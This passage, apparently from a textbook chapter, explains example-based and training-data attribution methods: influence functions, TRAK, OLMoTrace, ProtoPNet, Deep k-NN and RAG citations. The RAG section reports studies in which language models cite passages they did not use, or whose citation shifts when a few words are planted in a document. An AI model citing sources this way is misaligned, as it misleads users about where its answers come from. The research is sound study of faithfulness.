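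A training picture of a dog can help a model recognize a fish because the model's last layer is a weighted sum of internal features. Training on the dog picture lowers the fish score of images with similar features, and the same change in the weights can raise the fish score of an image with opposite features.

Similarity is a good guide to influence for a model that compares new cases directly with old ones, but it can be a very poor guide for a model that learns its own features.

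### Neighbours inside a network

To find neighbours by representation similarity, an explainer runs every training record through the network and stores the activations at some layer, often the last one before the output. It does the same for the new case and picks the records with the closest activations. This is ordinary k-nearest neighbours, using the network's activations instead of the input features.

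Kenny and Keane's *twin-systems* refine this idea by pairing a neural network with a case-based reasoning system, which handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), the network makes the prediction, and its twin explains it with cases from the same data set, using weights from the network to decide which cases count as similar. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) excludes systems in which a network supplies the weights but the case-based part makes the prediction, because those systems don't use the cases to explain the network.

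Most methods of this type compare plain activations. Twin-systems compare *feature contributions*, which are activations multiplied by the weights that connect them to the predicted class. Suppose a network for the bank has two units in its last layer, with weights of 0.1 and 2 towards refusal, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 3:

| | Activations | Contributions | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
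| Applicant | (3, 2) | (0.3, 4) | 4.3 |
| Borrower P | (3, 1) | (0.3, 2) | 2.3 |
| Borrower Q | (6, 2) | (0.6, 4) | 4.6 |

P is closer to the applicant than Q when distance is measured by activations (1 versus 3), but P differs from her on the unit that matters, and the network would have approved him. Q is closer when distance is measured by contributions (0.3 versus 2), and the network refuses Q for much the same reason as it refuses her.

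*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) gives two advantages of using contributions to find neighbours. The neighbours tend to belong to the class that the network predicted, and similar features mattered for them. In its example, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the twin retrieves a training image of a 1. Someone looking for a similar image would probably have searched among the 6s and learned nothing about the mistake.

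The paper also notes that contributions make the twin's own predictions match the network's more closely, and treats this as evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. That is some evidence about which cases the network treats alike, though not about influence. Q would be just as near if the bank had held him back from training. (Whether retrieved neighbours change when someone randomises the network's weights is a separate test, which belongs with the other tests of dependence.)

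### Leave-one-out retraining and the influence function

The direct way to measure a training record's influence is leave-one-out, which retrains the model without that record. A bank with 10,000 records would have to train 10,000 more models to score them all.

The *influence function* estimates the same change from the finished model. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for small linear models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning. It starts from the *loss*, a number for how badly the model does on a record. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives the direction in which a record pulls them, and how hard. The estimate then works like this:

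1. When training has finished, the pulls of all the records cancel out. If they didn't, the parameters would still be moving.
2. Deleting a record z removes its pull, so the remaining pulls no longer cancel.
3. The parameters move until they do. The distance depends on how quickly the pulls change as the parameters move. The *Hessian*, H, a table of second derivatives of the average loss, records this.
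4. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move restores the balance. Where it is nearly flat, the parameters have to move a long way. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian converts a pull into a move.

For n training records, this gives

parameters without z − parameters with z ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. To get the effect on a particular case, the explainer multiplies this by the gradient of the loss on that case:

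change in loss on the case ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(case)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, deleting z would increase the loss, so z was helpful.

The eight points that k-means divided into two clusters provide a simple check of this. A centroid μ minimises the average of half the squared distance to its members. The gradient for a member x is μ − x, and the Hessian multiplies by 1. For (9,8) in group B, the gradient is (7,6) − (9,8) = (−2,−2). Dividing by the group's four members gives (−0.5,−0.5), so the influence function predicts that deleting (9,8) would move the centroid from (7,6) to (6.5,5.5). The true new centroid is (6.33,5.33).

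The estimate is a quarter too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with (9,8) still included. Without that point, the centroid is the average of three members instead of four. In a cluster of 1,000, the estimate would be 0.1% too small. Here, it still correctly predicts that the query at (4,4) would switch to B, because B's estimated centroid, (6.5,5.5), is 2.92 away, closer than A's.

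### What influence adds to similarity

For logistic regression, the influence formula contains the similarity between the two inputs, with some adjustments. Training records that the model fits badly count for more, which is why outliers can have a large effect. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to directions in which the training data vary little, because few other records constrain the model there.

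Koh and Liang tested how much the inverse Hessian matters on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left it out, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful. One was so unlike the test image, by the model's measure, that it made the model less confident that the image was a 7.

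Koh and Liang's hospital example shows what this can add to an explanation from parameters. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three returns among four children, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set.

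The problem was not obvious from the coefficients, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influence for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed it away. Much like the clerk's mislabelled loans, this was a fault in the records that was hard to see in the parameters.

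The sign of an influence score can depend on which loss is measured. Koh and Liang measured the loss on the correct answer, so a helpful record supports that answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the loss on the model's own prediction, so a positive score means that deleting the record would make the model less confident in its prediction. When the prediction is wrong and there are only two classes, the same record gets opposite signs under the two conventions. An applicant who wants to know which records led to her refusal needs the second convention, whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

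### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

*TracIn* estimates influence from the training run instead of from its end point. Each time training uses a record, it moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss on that record. If the gradient for the test case points the same way, the step also reduces the loss there. TracIn adds up these effects over copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints:

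TracIn(z, case) = Σ_t η_t × ∇L(case, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here θ_t are the parameters at checkpoint t, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The method needs no Hessian, but it misses what happened between checkpoints. It can also give different scores to two copies of the same record, as Zhang and colleagues note, whereas leave-one-out and influence functions score them identically.

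*Datamodels* go back to retraining, but delete records in bulk. The explainer trains many models on random subsets of the data and notes each one's output for the case in question. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which records were present:

output ≈ w₀ + Σ_j w_j × (1 if record j was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The coefficient w_j is record j's influence. This is LIME's method with training records in place of features. It takes a lot of compute because every data point for the regression requires a full training run. The models trained for the regression need not include the one the bank uses. The coefficients therefore describe what the bank's training procedure tends to produce from its data, and may not accurately describe the details of the network that refused the applicant.

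TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) is designed to produce similar scores with much less computation. It approximates a trained network by a linear model around its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the results over a few trained networks. According to Barez and colleagues, its scores are about as good as those of datamodels.

### When the estimates fail in deep networks

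Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits, the two matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86, even though the network had not fully converged and its loss did not have the bowl shape that the theory assumes.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. They took the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on a test image, retrained without each one, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates put the images in exactly the right order. These results are for networks trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters:

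| Network | Digits, hardest test image | Digits, typical test image | CIFAR-10 photographs, hardest | CIFAR-10 photographs, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the small network to ResNet50 is too large to dismiss. In a flower classifier small enough for the Hessian to be calculated exactly, removing weight decay cut the correlation from 0.97 to about 0.51, so the approximations used for large Hessians are not the only cause of low correlations. But VGG13 did better without weight decay on the photographs.

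On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Retraining was also a poor standard of comparison here. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more rounds without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are ordinary errors, from treating a curved function as straight and from solving the equations approximately. In most networks, these were at least ten times smaller than the rest of the gap, which came from differences in what the two procedures measure:

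- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from the one the original network found, while the influence function looks only at changes near the original.
- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers usually add a *damping* term, which has the effect of keeping the new parameters close to the old ones.
- If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training, so part of the change has nothing to do with the deleted record.

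What the influence function does approximate, according to Bae and colleagues, is the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the trained network and looks for new parameters that minimise

drift in predictions − (1/n) × loss on the deleted record + (λ/2) × squared change in parameters

The drift is an average over the training data, and λ is the amount of damping. The network should get worse on the deleted record but otherwise change as little as possible.

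This reply explains a good deal. For example, extra ImageNet training changed the loss by 0.679, so unfinished training was contaminating the comparison. But differences between solutions reached from scratch cannot explain the low correlations Basu and colleagues found, because they restarted their retraining from the trained parameters. The close match with the new target is also partly built in, since the damped influence function, with a standard approximation to the Hessian, is the exact rate of change of that target. The experiments only had to show that deleting a whole record is a small enough change for the rate to remain accurate.

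Which question matters depends on who is asking. Bae and colleagues argue that an engineer looking for mislabelled records can use the answer to either one. An applicant who says the bank would have approved her without the clerk's errors is making a claim about a model trained without those errors. A score that describes a minimal adjustment to the existing network does not settle her claim. Retraining may not settle it either if two training runs on the same corrected data give different decisions.

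### Text matching in language models

Retraining a large language model once for each training document, with that document left out, is infeasible. One alternative is to search the training text for matches to the model's output instead of measuring influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text.

OLMoTrace relies on a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the system can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. For each word in the answer, the system finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training text, then discards any passage that is part of a longer match.

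An OLMoTrace match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without them. If two models trained on the same text produced the same sentence, OLMoTrace would return the same documents for both. Barez and colleagues therefore describe it as a retrieval tool for finding text that a model may have memorised.

Exact matching also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace had an advantage on seven-token snippets, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind the paper's preferred method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each renamed variable breaks the match into fragments that many files share.

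The matching text also may not be the part of the output that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B, an open language model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably just a few words long, so it can't contain many matches. Still, someone who wanted to know why the model judged an act wrong would mostly get the sources of its phrasing.

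### Gradient-based methods in language models

Gradients can identify influential training text that shares no wording with the output. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text was about a singer's career, but it consisted of English sentences followed by Chinese translations.

The main obstacle is the Hessian, which would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 4 billion parameters. A standard approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. Researchers now use a more accurate version, EK-FAC, on language models.

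Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well such methods find the right documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that stated them. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured the share of those documents that each method ranked in its top N.

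With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost nothing. Comparing the model's final-layer representations worked poorly throughout, which is direct evidence that representation similarity is a weak substitute for influence. BM25 performed best. It is a decades-old search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, without using the model.

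BM25 had an easy task because the invented functions had unique names, but its success showed that the clues were in the documents. Yu and colleagues found two reasons why the gradients had missed them. First, only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes their effect. Second, for a token to which the model gives probability p, the usual gradient of the loss includes a factor of 1 − p. Once the model has learned to predict a token with 99% confidence, this factor reduces the token's contribution to a hundredth, even if that token taught the model the fact.

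They removed this factor by using a different loss, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple comparison of gradients originally found 1% of the correct documents. It found 35% with the new loss, 30% with the ten-token rule, and 100% with both. So some of the earlier failures came from how researchers had calculated the scores, not from a lack of information in the gradients.

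### How well language-model scores agree with retraining

Finding documents that state a fact differs somewhat from measuring their influence. If 50 documents state it, the model would probably know it without any one of them, so leave-one-out could give each a score near zero. Deleting many of them at once is a better test of influence.

Yu and colleagues did this with FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts. In the set-up that *TRAK* (2023) describes, researchers fine-tune a language model on short texts and keep only the facts that it gets right afterwards but not before. Yu and colleagues deleted the texts that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured the fall in accuracy. At the largest number of deletions, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's usual scores and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, it fell by 30% with the usual scores and by 46% with both changes. These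 results measure the real effects of deleting groups of texts from fine-tuning. They do not show that the order within a group is right, or that the scores would be reliable for a model's original training.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They train one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then find the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. The idea is that if training on the output changes the model's fit to a passage, the passage probably affected the output. Because the score is an absolute difference, it does not show whether a passage encouraged or discouraged the output.

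They tested this on small models they had trained from scratch. As a quick check, they trained a model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a single Wikipedia passage, BM25 produced the largest change, 159% against 134% for their own method. For 20 passages from old books, where the aim was to trace style, their method produced a change of 471% and BM25 produced 104%. Word overlap seems to be a better guide to facts than to style. They also retrained without the top-ranked passages, and the loss rose most when their method had chosen the passages to remove. But they did this for only four test texts, with models trained on 2 million tokens.

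These results are encouraging for gradient-based methods but far from conclusive. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. The main set of tests by Yu and colleagues also took a lot of computation, about 2,400 GPU-hours for a fairly small model and a small collection of documents.

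### Which methods reach the data through the model

All these explainers can produce the same kind of answer, a list of records or documents. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the bank replaced its model with another that gave the applicant the same output, and to ask whether her list would change:

| Method | What the explainer reads | Could the list change? |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | data points | no |
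| OLMoTrace | the output and the training text | no |
| Representation neighbours and twin-systems | parameters and data points | yes |
| Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK | parameters and data points | yes |
| Leave-one-out and datamodels | data points and the outputs of retrained models | yes, if the new model needs a different training procedure |

Only resemblance uses the data alone. OLMoTrace searches only the data, but the model supplies the text to search for. The other methods reach the data through a model, so labeling them "purely data-driven" on their fact sheets would be wrong, even though the applicant would see only past borrowers.

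An explanation must use the model to show that a training example influenced it, but using the model isn't enough. Twin-systems use the network's own weights and can still return a borrower who had no effect on the network. A bank that tells an applicant she was refused "because of" certain borrowers needs evidence of what would have happened if they had not been in the training data. In a deep network, an influence score only estimates this.

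## Models that predict by comparing with stored examples

Twin-systems and influence functions look for training examples after a model has made its prediction. Other models store examples and predict by comparing new cases with them, as plain k-nearest neighbours does with borrowers' incomes and loans. In a neural network, the comparison uses learned features, so an explanation that shows the examples draws on both the model and the data. The explanation is also ante-hoc if the examples helped to produce the prediction, but in some designs the example shown played no part in it.

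### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Their main test was to tell apart 200 species of bird. The network works in three stages:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each describing roughly one part of the picture.
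2. A prototype layer stores ten vectors per species, called *prototypes*. For each prototype, it finds the closest vector in the grid and converts the distance d into a similarity score.
3. A final layer multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a perfect match scores 9.2. In one test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype. With a weight of 1 on each, these two matches add 10.9 to the total for red-bellied woodpecker.

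Training adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. At this point the final weights are fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others, and the loss is

classification error + λ₁ × (distance to own prototypes) − λ₂ × (distance to other species' prototypes)

Each distance is the squared distance between the closest prototype and the closest part of the image, averaged over the training images. The λ's weight the two terms. The loss is therefore lower when the network places some part of every woodpecker photograph near a woodpecker prototype, and every part far from the prototypes of other species.

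The resulting prototypes are learned vectors that need not match any real photograph. The next step, *projection*, replaces each one with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species. Training then readjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow".

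Projection turns a centroid-like prototype into a medoid-like one, which is both a parameter and a piece of training data. This changes the model and can change its predictions. Suppose we project the centroids in the k-means model of the eight points, and B's moves to (7,5). A's centroid could move to any of A's four members, since all are equally close to it. If it moves to (2,2), the query (4,4) stays in A, but if it moves to (1,1), the query switches to B. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species has a large enough lead. Their formula implies that with ten prototypes per species, this guarantee requires a lead of more than 13.8 points, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing contributed together.

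ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs was 76 to 80%, depending on the image network it used. The difference from the same network's accuracy without prototypes ranged from 2.9 points higher to 3.5 points lower. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes behind each answer.

The finished network needs only the prototype vectors, so deleting the training photographs would not change its predictions, although nobody could then see what a prototype stood for. The predictions also depend on photographs that the explanation never shows, because all the training images and the ImageNet photographs used for pretraining shaped how the network measures distance. The outline of the displayed patch comes from a separate step, and the network does not use it to classify a bird. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 similarity map to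 the size of the photograph and draw a rectangle around the top 5% of values.

### Similar to the network, but not to a person

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks of this type, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) challenge the third reason. They argue that the explanation makes sense to a person only if the patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people. They found cases where the network treated patches as similar that look different to people, and cases where it treated patches as different that look similar to people.

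In one experiment, researchers changed the colour values in part of a test photograph by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. Before the change, the network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head with the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype with the bird's stomach, with a higher score. It still named the right species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

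In the other experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. After training, compressed test photographs of the first group matched their prototypes well. The uncompressed versions look almost the same to a person, but their similarity scores were much lower. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations still showed a wing next to a similar wing. A bank's model could develop the same fault if the bank had scanned the forms of its defaulters on an older machine.

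These experiments show that the mismatch can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried two remedies, data augmentation and training on deliberately altered images. Both made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy. An earlier proposal, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and adds a separate method to explain its prototypes. The added method gives a post-hoc explanation of an ante-hoc one, so it needs checking like any other post-hoc method.

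### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel took a different approach in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). They train a network in the usual way, with no special objective, and change only how it predicts. First they run every training example through the finished network and store the output of each layer. A new input then goes through these steps:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose outputs are most similar to the new input's.
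2. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label.
3. Compare that count with the counts for a *calibration set*, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. The label's score is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high.
4. Predict the label with the highest score. This score is the prediction's *credibility*.

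Suppose the bank does this with a three-layer network and five neighbours per layer. Of the applicant's 15 neighbours, 13 defaulted and 2 repaid, so the count of neighbours with a different outcome is 2 for "default" and 13 for "repay". If 60 out of 100 calibration borrowers have a count of 2 or more, and 3 have a count of 13 or more, "default" scores 0.6 and "repay" scores 0.03. The model predicts "default" because it has the higher score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. A low credibility would mean that the training data give little support to any label.

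The method hardly affects accuracy. On handwritten digits, it scored 99.1%, against 99.2% for the network alone. On house numbers it scored 90.9% against 90.6%, and on traffic signs 93.6% against 93.4%. It requires a lot of storage and searching, because an early layer can produce tens of thousands of numbers for every training image. Papernot and McDaniel use a fast search that narrows the training set to a list of candidates, so it may miss some of the true neighbours.

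Here the neighbours determine the prediction, together with a calibration set that the applicant never sees. In the paper's main example of an explanation, however, a popular image network had already labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel then retrieved the ten training images with that label that were most similar in the last hidden layer. These images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with the ball in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the network's answer changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players in front of green backgrounds.

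The image network had made both predictions by itself, so this was ordinary post-hoc retrieval. An earlier study had pointed to skin colour, and the neighbours suggested that the ball had mattered too. Removing the ball changed the answer, which was better evidence that it mattered.

### Provenance Networks

The networks that Kayyam and Gopal propose learn to name a training example directly, without searching for it. In the single-branch version, the network has one output for every training image. Its objective is to give a high probability to the right image's index:

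loss = −log(probability of the target index)

To classify a new image, the network picks the most active index and copies that training image's label, so the example determines the prediction. A network that only memorises does badly on new images, so Kayyam and Gopal sometimes replace the target with a random training image of the same class. More of this mixing improves classification, but the image the network selects may be no more relevant than others in its class.

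The two-branch version avoids this trade-off. One branch predicts the class and the other predicts the index, using some shared layers, and training minimises the sum of their losses. In the *class-conditional* form, the index branch chooses only among training images of the predicted class. These are the classification accuracies:

| Data set | One branch, memorisation only | One branch, half the targets mixed | Two branches, class-conditional |
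|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 76.6% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 30.3% | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 8.0% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 8.4% | 9.3% | 82.6% |

But the two-branch network gets its accuracy by predicting the class without the example, so removing the index branch from the finished network would not change any class prediction. Kayyam and Gopal describe the retrieved image as the one most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but the loss only trains the index branch to recognise training images and does not measure what the network would have predicted if trained without them.

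Their own figures show that the branches can often disagree. When the index branch could choose from any class, one of their largest networks classified 91.4% of FashionMNIST test images correctly, but the top retrieved example belonged to the right class for only 63.5% of them. So for at least 27.9% of the images, the network gave the right class but retrieved an example from a different one. The class-conditional form prevents this by retrieving only examples from the predicted class, but the example still plays no part in the decision.

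Kayyam and Gopal acknowledge that the method is hard to scale. Their single-branch network for 60,000 images has about 123 million weights in its last layer alone. The index branch becomes less accurate as the training set grows. It also requires more computation and may harm performance on the main task. They suggest training on a representative subset. With 30% of the MNIST images, the class branch still reached 98.9% accuracy, but the network cannot retrieve images outside the subset.

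### Language models that cite what they retrieve

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system finds passages related to a question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer, often with citations. The passages are data, but usually not training data. If the bank added a new lending policy, the model could cite it the same day without retraining. The model may not need the passage it cites, because it also retains facts from training in its parameters (its *parametric memory*).

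In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations check only for support. A model can use what it learned in training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*, and systems that write the answer before searching for a source do it by design.

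The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite sources in its answers. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words from a statement in its answer into a document it had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again. When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was unrelated, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

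In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article was still available.

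Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. The control, which had no planted words, mattered most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited 79 to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer with the planted words, and all of them without. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the planted words accounted for 11 to 20%. They also tested three models that other researchers had trained further with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement in the models' citations.

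A moved citation shows that the model can choose citations by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the answer more directly by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking again. If the passage named a different actor and the model still answered "Heath Ledger", the name must have come from its parameters. Across six models, counting different sizes separately, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from the parameters. With the most cautious substitutions, which they tried on two models, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5%. Within one family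 of models, the rate rose with model size.

This test could overstate the problem, because a model that would have relied on the true passage may answer from memory when the false fact is implausible. Even so, the usual check, in which a second model judges whether the passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at detecting claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. An applicant who looked up the lending policy cited in her refusal letter would find that it supports the decision, but she couldn't tell that the model might have refused her under a different policy too.

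### Whether examples help people more than heat maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested explanations on people who were classifying images with help from an AI system. One task used ImageNet's everyday categories and the other dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart. Some participants saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most, and others saw the nearest training images. Overall, heat maps were no more effective than the training images. On dog breeds, people using the AI with heat maps did worse than the AI alone. Automatic quality scores for heat maps were also poor predictors of how well people did with them.

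The 2026 study of fraud analysts also found discouraging results for Shapley scores. But neither study shows that examples are more faithful to the model. If the nearest training images show a different breed from the one the AI named, a person can spot the mistake even if the AI didn't use those images.

### Does using the example make the explanation true?

Chen and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations reflect how it classifies images, because they are "actually used during classification". With another network, someone can find images that strongly activate one of its units and call them prototypes, but the network doesn't use those images in its calculations, so the explanation may be wrong. ProtoPNet's similarity scores, multiplied by their weights, add up exactly to the total for each species. Reporting these weighted scores is like breaking the loan score into its terms.

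In Hoffmann and colleagues' JPEG experiment, the network used its prototypes exactly as ProtoPNet is supposed to, but a person looking at the matching wings would have wrongly concluded that their shape or colour determined the match. The explanation identifies the stored example that matched, but not which shared features the network used to match it.

The two sides are assessing different claims. One is that a patch added 6.5 to the score, which is true by construction. The other is that the network chose the species because the heads look alike, which is a hypothesis about the image network that only tests such as altering the photograph can support. Two-branch provenance networks and language models with citations don't guarantee even the first kind of claim, because they can give the same answer without the example they show.

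If the bank used a ProtoPNet to read scanned applications, it could truthfully tell the applicant that part of her form matched part of a defaulter's form, and how much the match raised her refusal score. The match could be in her debts or in the marks left by an old scanner, and the bank would have to change one of them and run the model again to find out which.

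## Splitting one prediction over parameters and training points together

ProtoPNet's similarity scores add up to its prediction, but they don't show how the training photographs shaped the network that computes them. A fuller explanation would split the prediction into one amount for each pair of a training point and a part of the model. This split can be done exactly for ridge regression, which is closely related to the bank's weighted sum.

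### Ridge regression, where the split is exact

*Ridge regression* fits a weighted sum to the training targets but also penalises large weights. For training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, it picks the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are two training points, (2,1) with a target of 2 and (0,1) with a target of −1.5, and λ is 1. The best weights are (1, −0.5).

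These weights are themselves a sum over the training points:

w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ = (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) / λ

The coefficient aᵢ is the model's remaining error on point i, divided by the penalty. The model outputs 1.5 for the first point, which is 0.5 too low, and −0.5 for the second, which is 1 too high. The penalty is 1, so the coefficients are 0.5 and −1. Then 0.5 × (2,1) − 1 × (0,1) gives (1, −0.5) again.

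For a new input (3,2), the prediction is 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. Because each weight is a sum over training points, each term of the prediction is too. Point i contributes aᵢ × xᵢⱼ × xⱼ through feature j:

| Training point | Through feature 1 | Through feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The column totals explain the prediction in terms of features, as the breakdown of the loan score did, and the row totals explain it in terms of training points. On a fact sheet, the first explanation would be labeled model-driven and the second data-driven, but both describe the same prediction and are computed from the same four numbers.

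The four numbers also show how much each point affects the prediction through each feature, which the totals don't. A table with 4 and 0 in the first row and −1 and −1 in the second would have the same totals, but the second point would then lower the prediction through both features, whereas here it has no effect through feature 1. A feature explanation and a separate list of influential points would not be enough to tell which table is correct.

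### Splitting the last layer of a neural network

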